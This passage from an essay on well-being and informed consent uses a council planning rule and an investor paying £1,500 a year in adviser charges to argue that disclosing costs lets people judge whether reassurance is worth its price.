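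Waiting for signs of regret wouldn't help here, because someone who obeys the council may never learn that they didn't have to. The mistake would hurt them but not the developer, who might even get a good rating. Asking the council which rule it is relying on takes one email and is worth doing before buying any timber.

The hardest of the three disagreements concerns an investor who says her adviser lets her sleep at night. At the Canadian charges described earlier, she pays £1,500 a year more on £100,000 than she would in a fund with a similar mix of investments. There is little reason to doubt that she feels calmer, but if she also claims the adviser is making her richer, the charges are better evidence than her recent returns, which depend largely on luck.

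Theories of well-being disagree about whether her calm is worth the money. *Money Doctors* treats this kind of reassurance as a real benefit, and on Sumner's view her judgement should stand if it is informed. The adviser could tell her the extra cost in pounds, explain that the fund would hold similar investments, and ask whether she still wants to pay. If she does, critics who point to her lower returns are measuring something she cares about less. If she is shocked, her satisfaction depended on not knowing the price. She might also find that one paid meeting a year with a planner calms her just as well for a few hundred pounds. Her present adviser earns more if nobody asks her whether the calm is worth the cost, so a regulator has good reason to require that someone ask.
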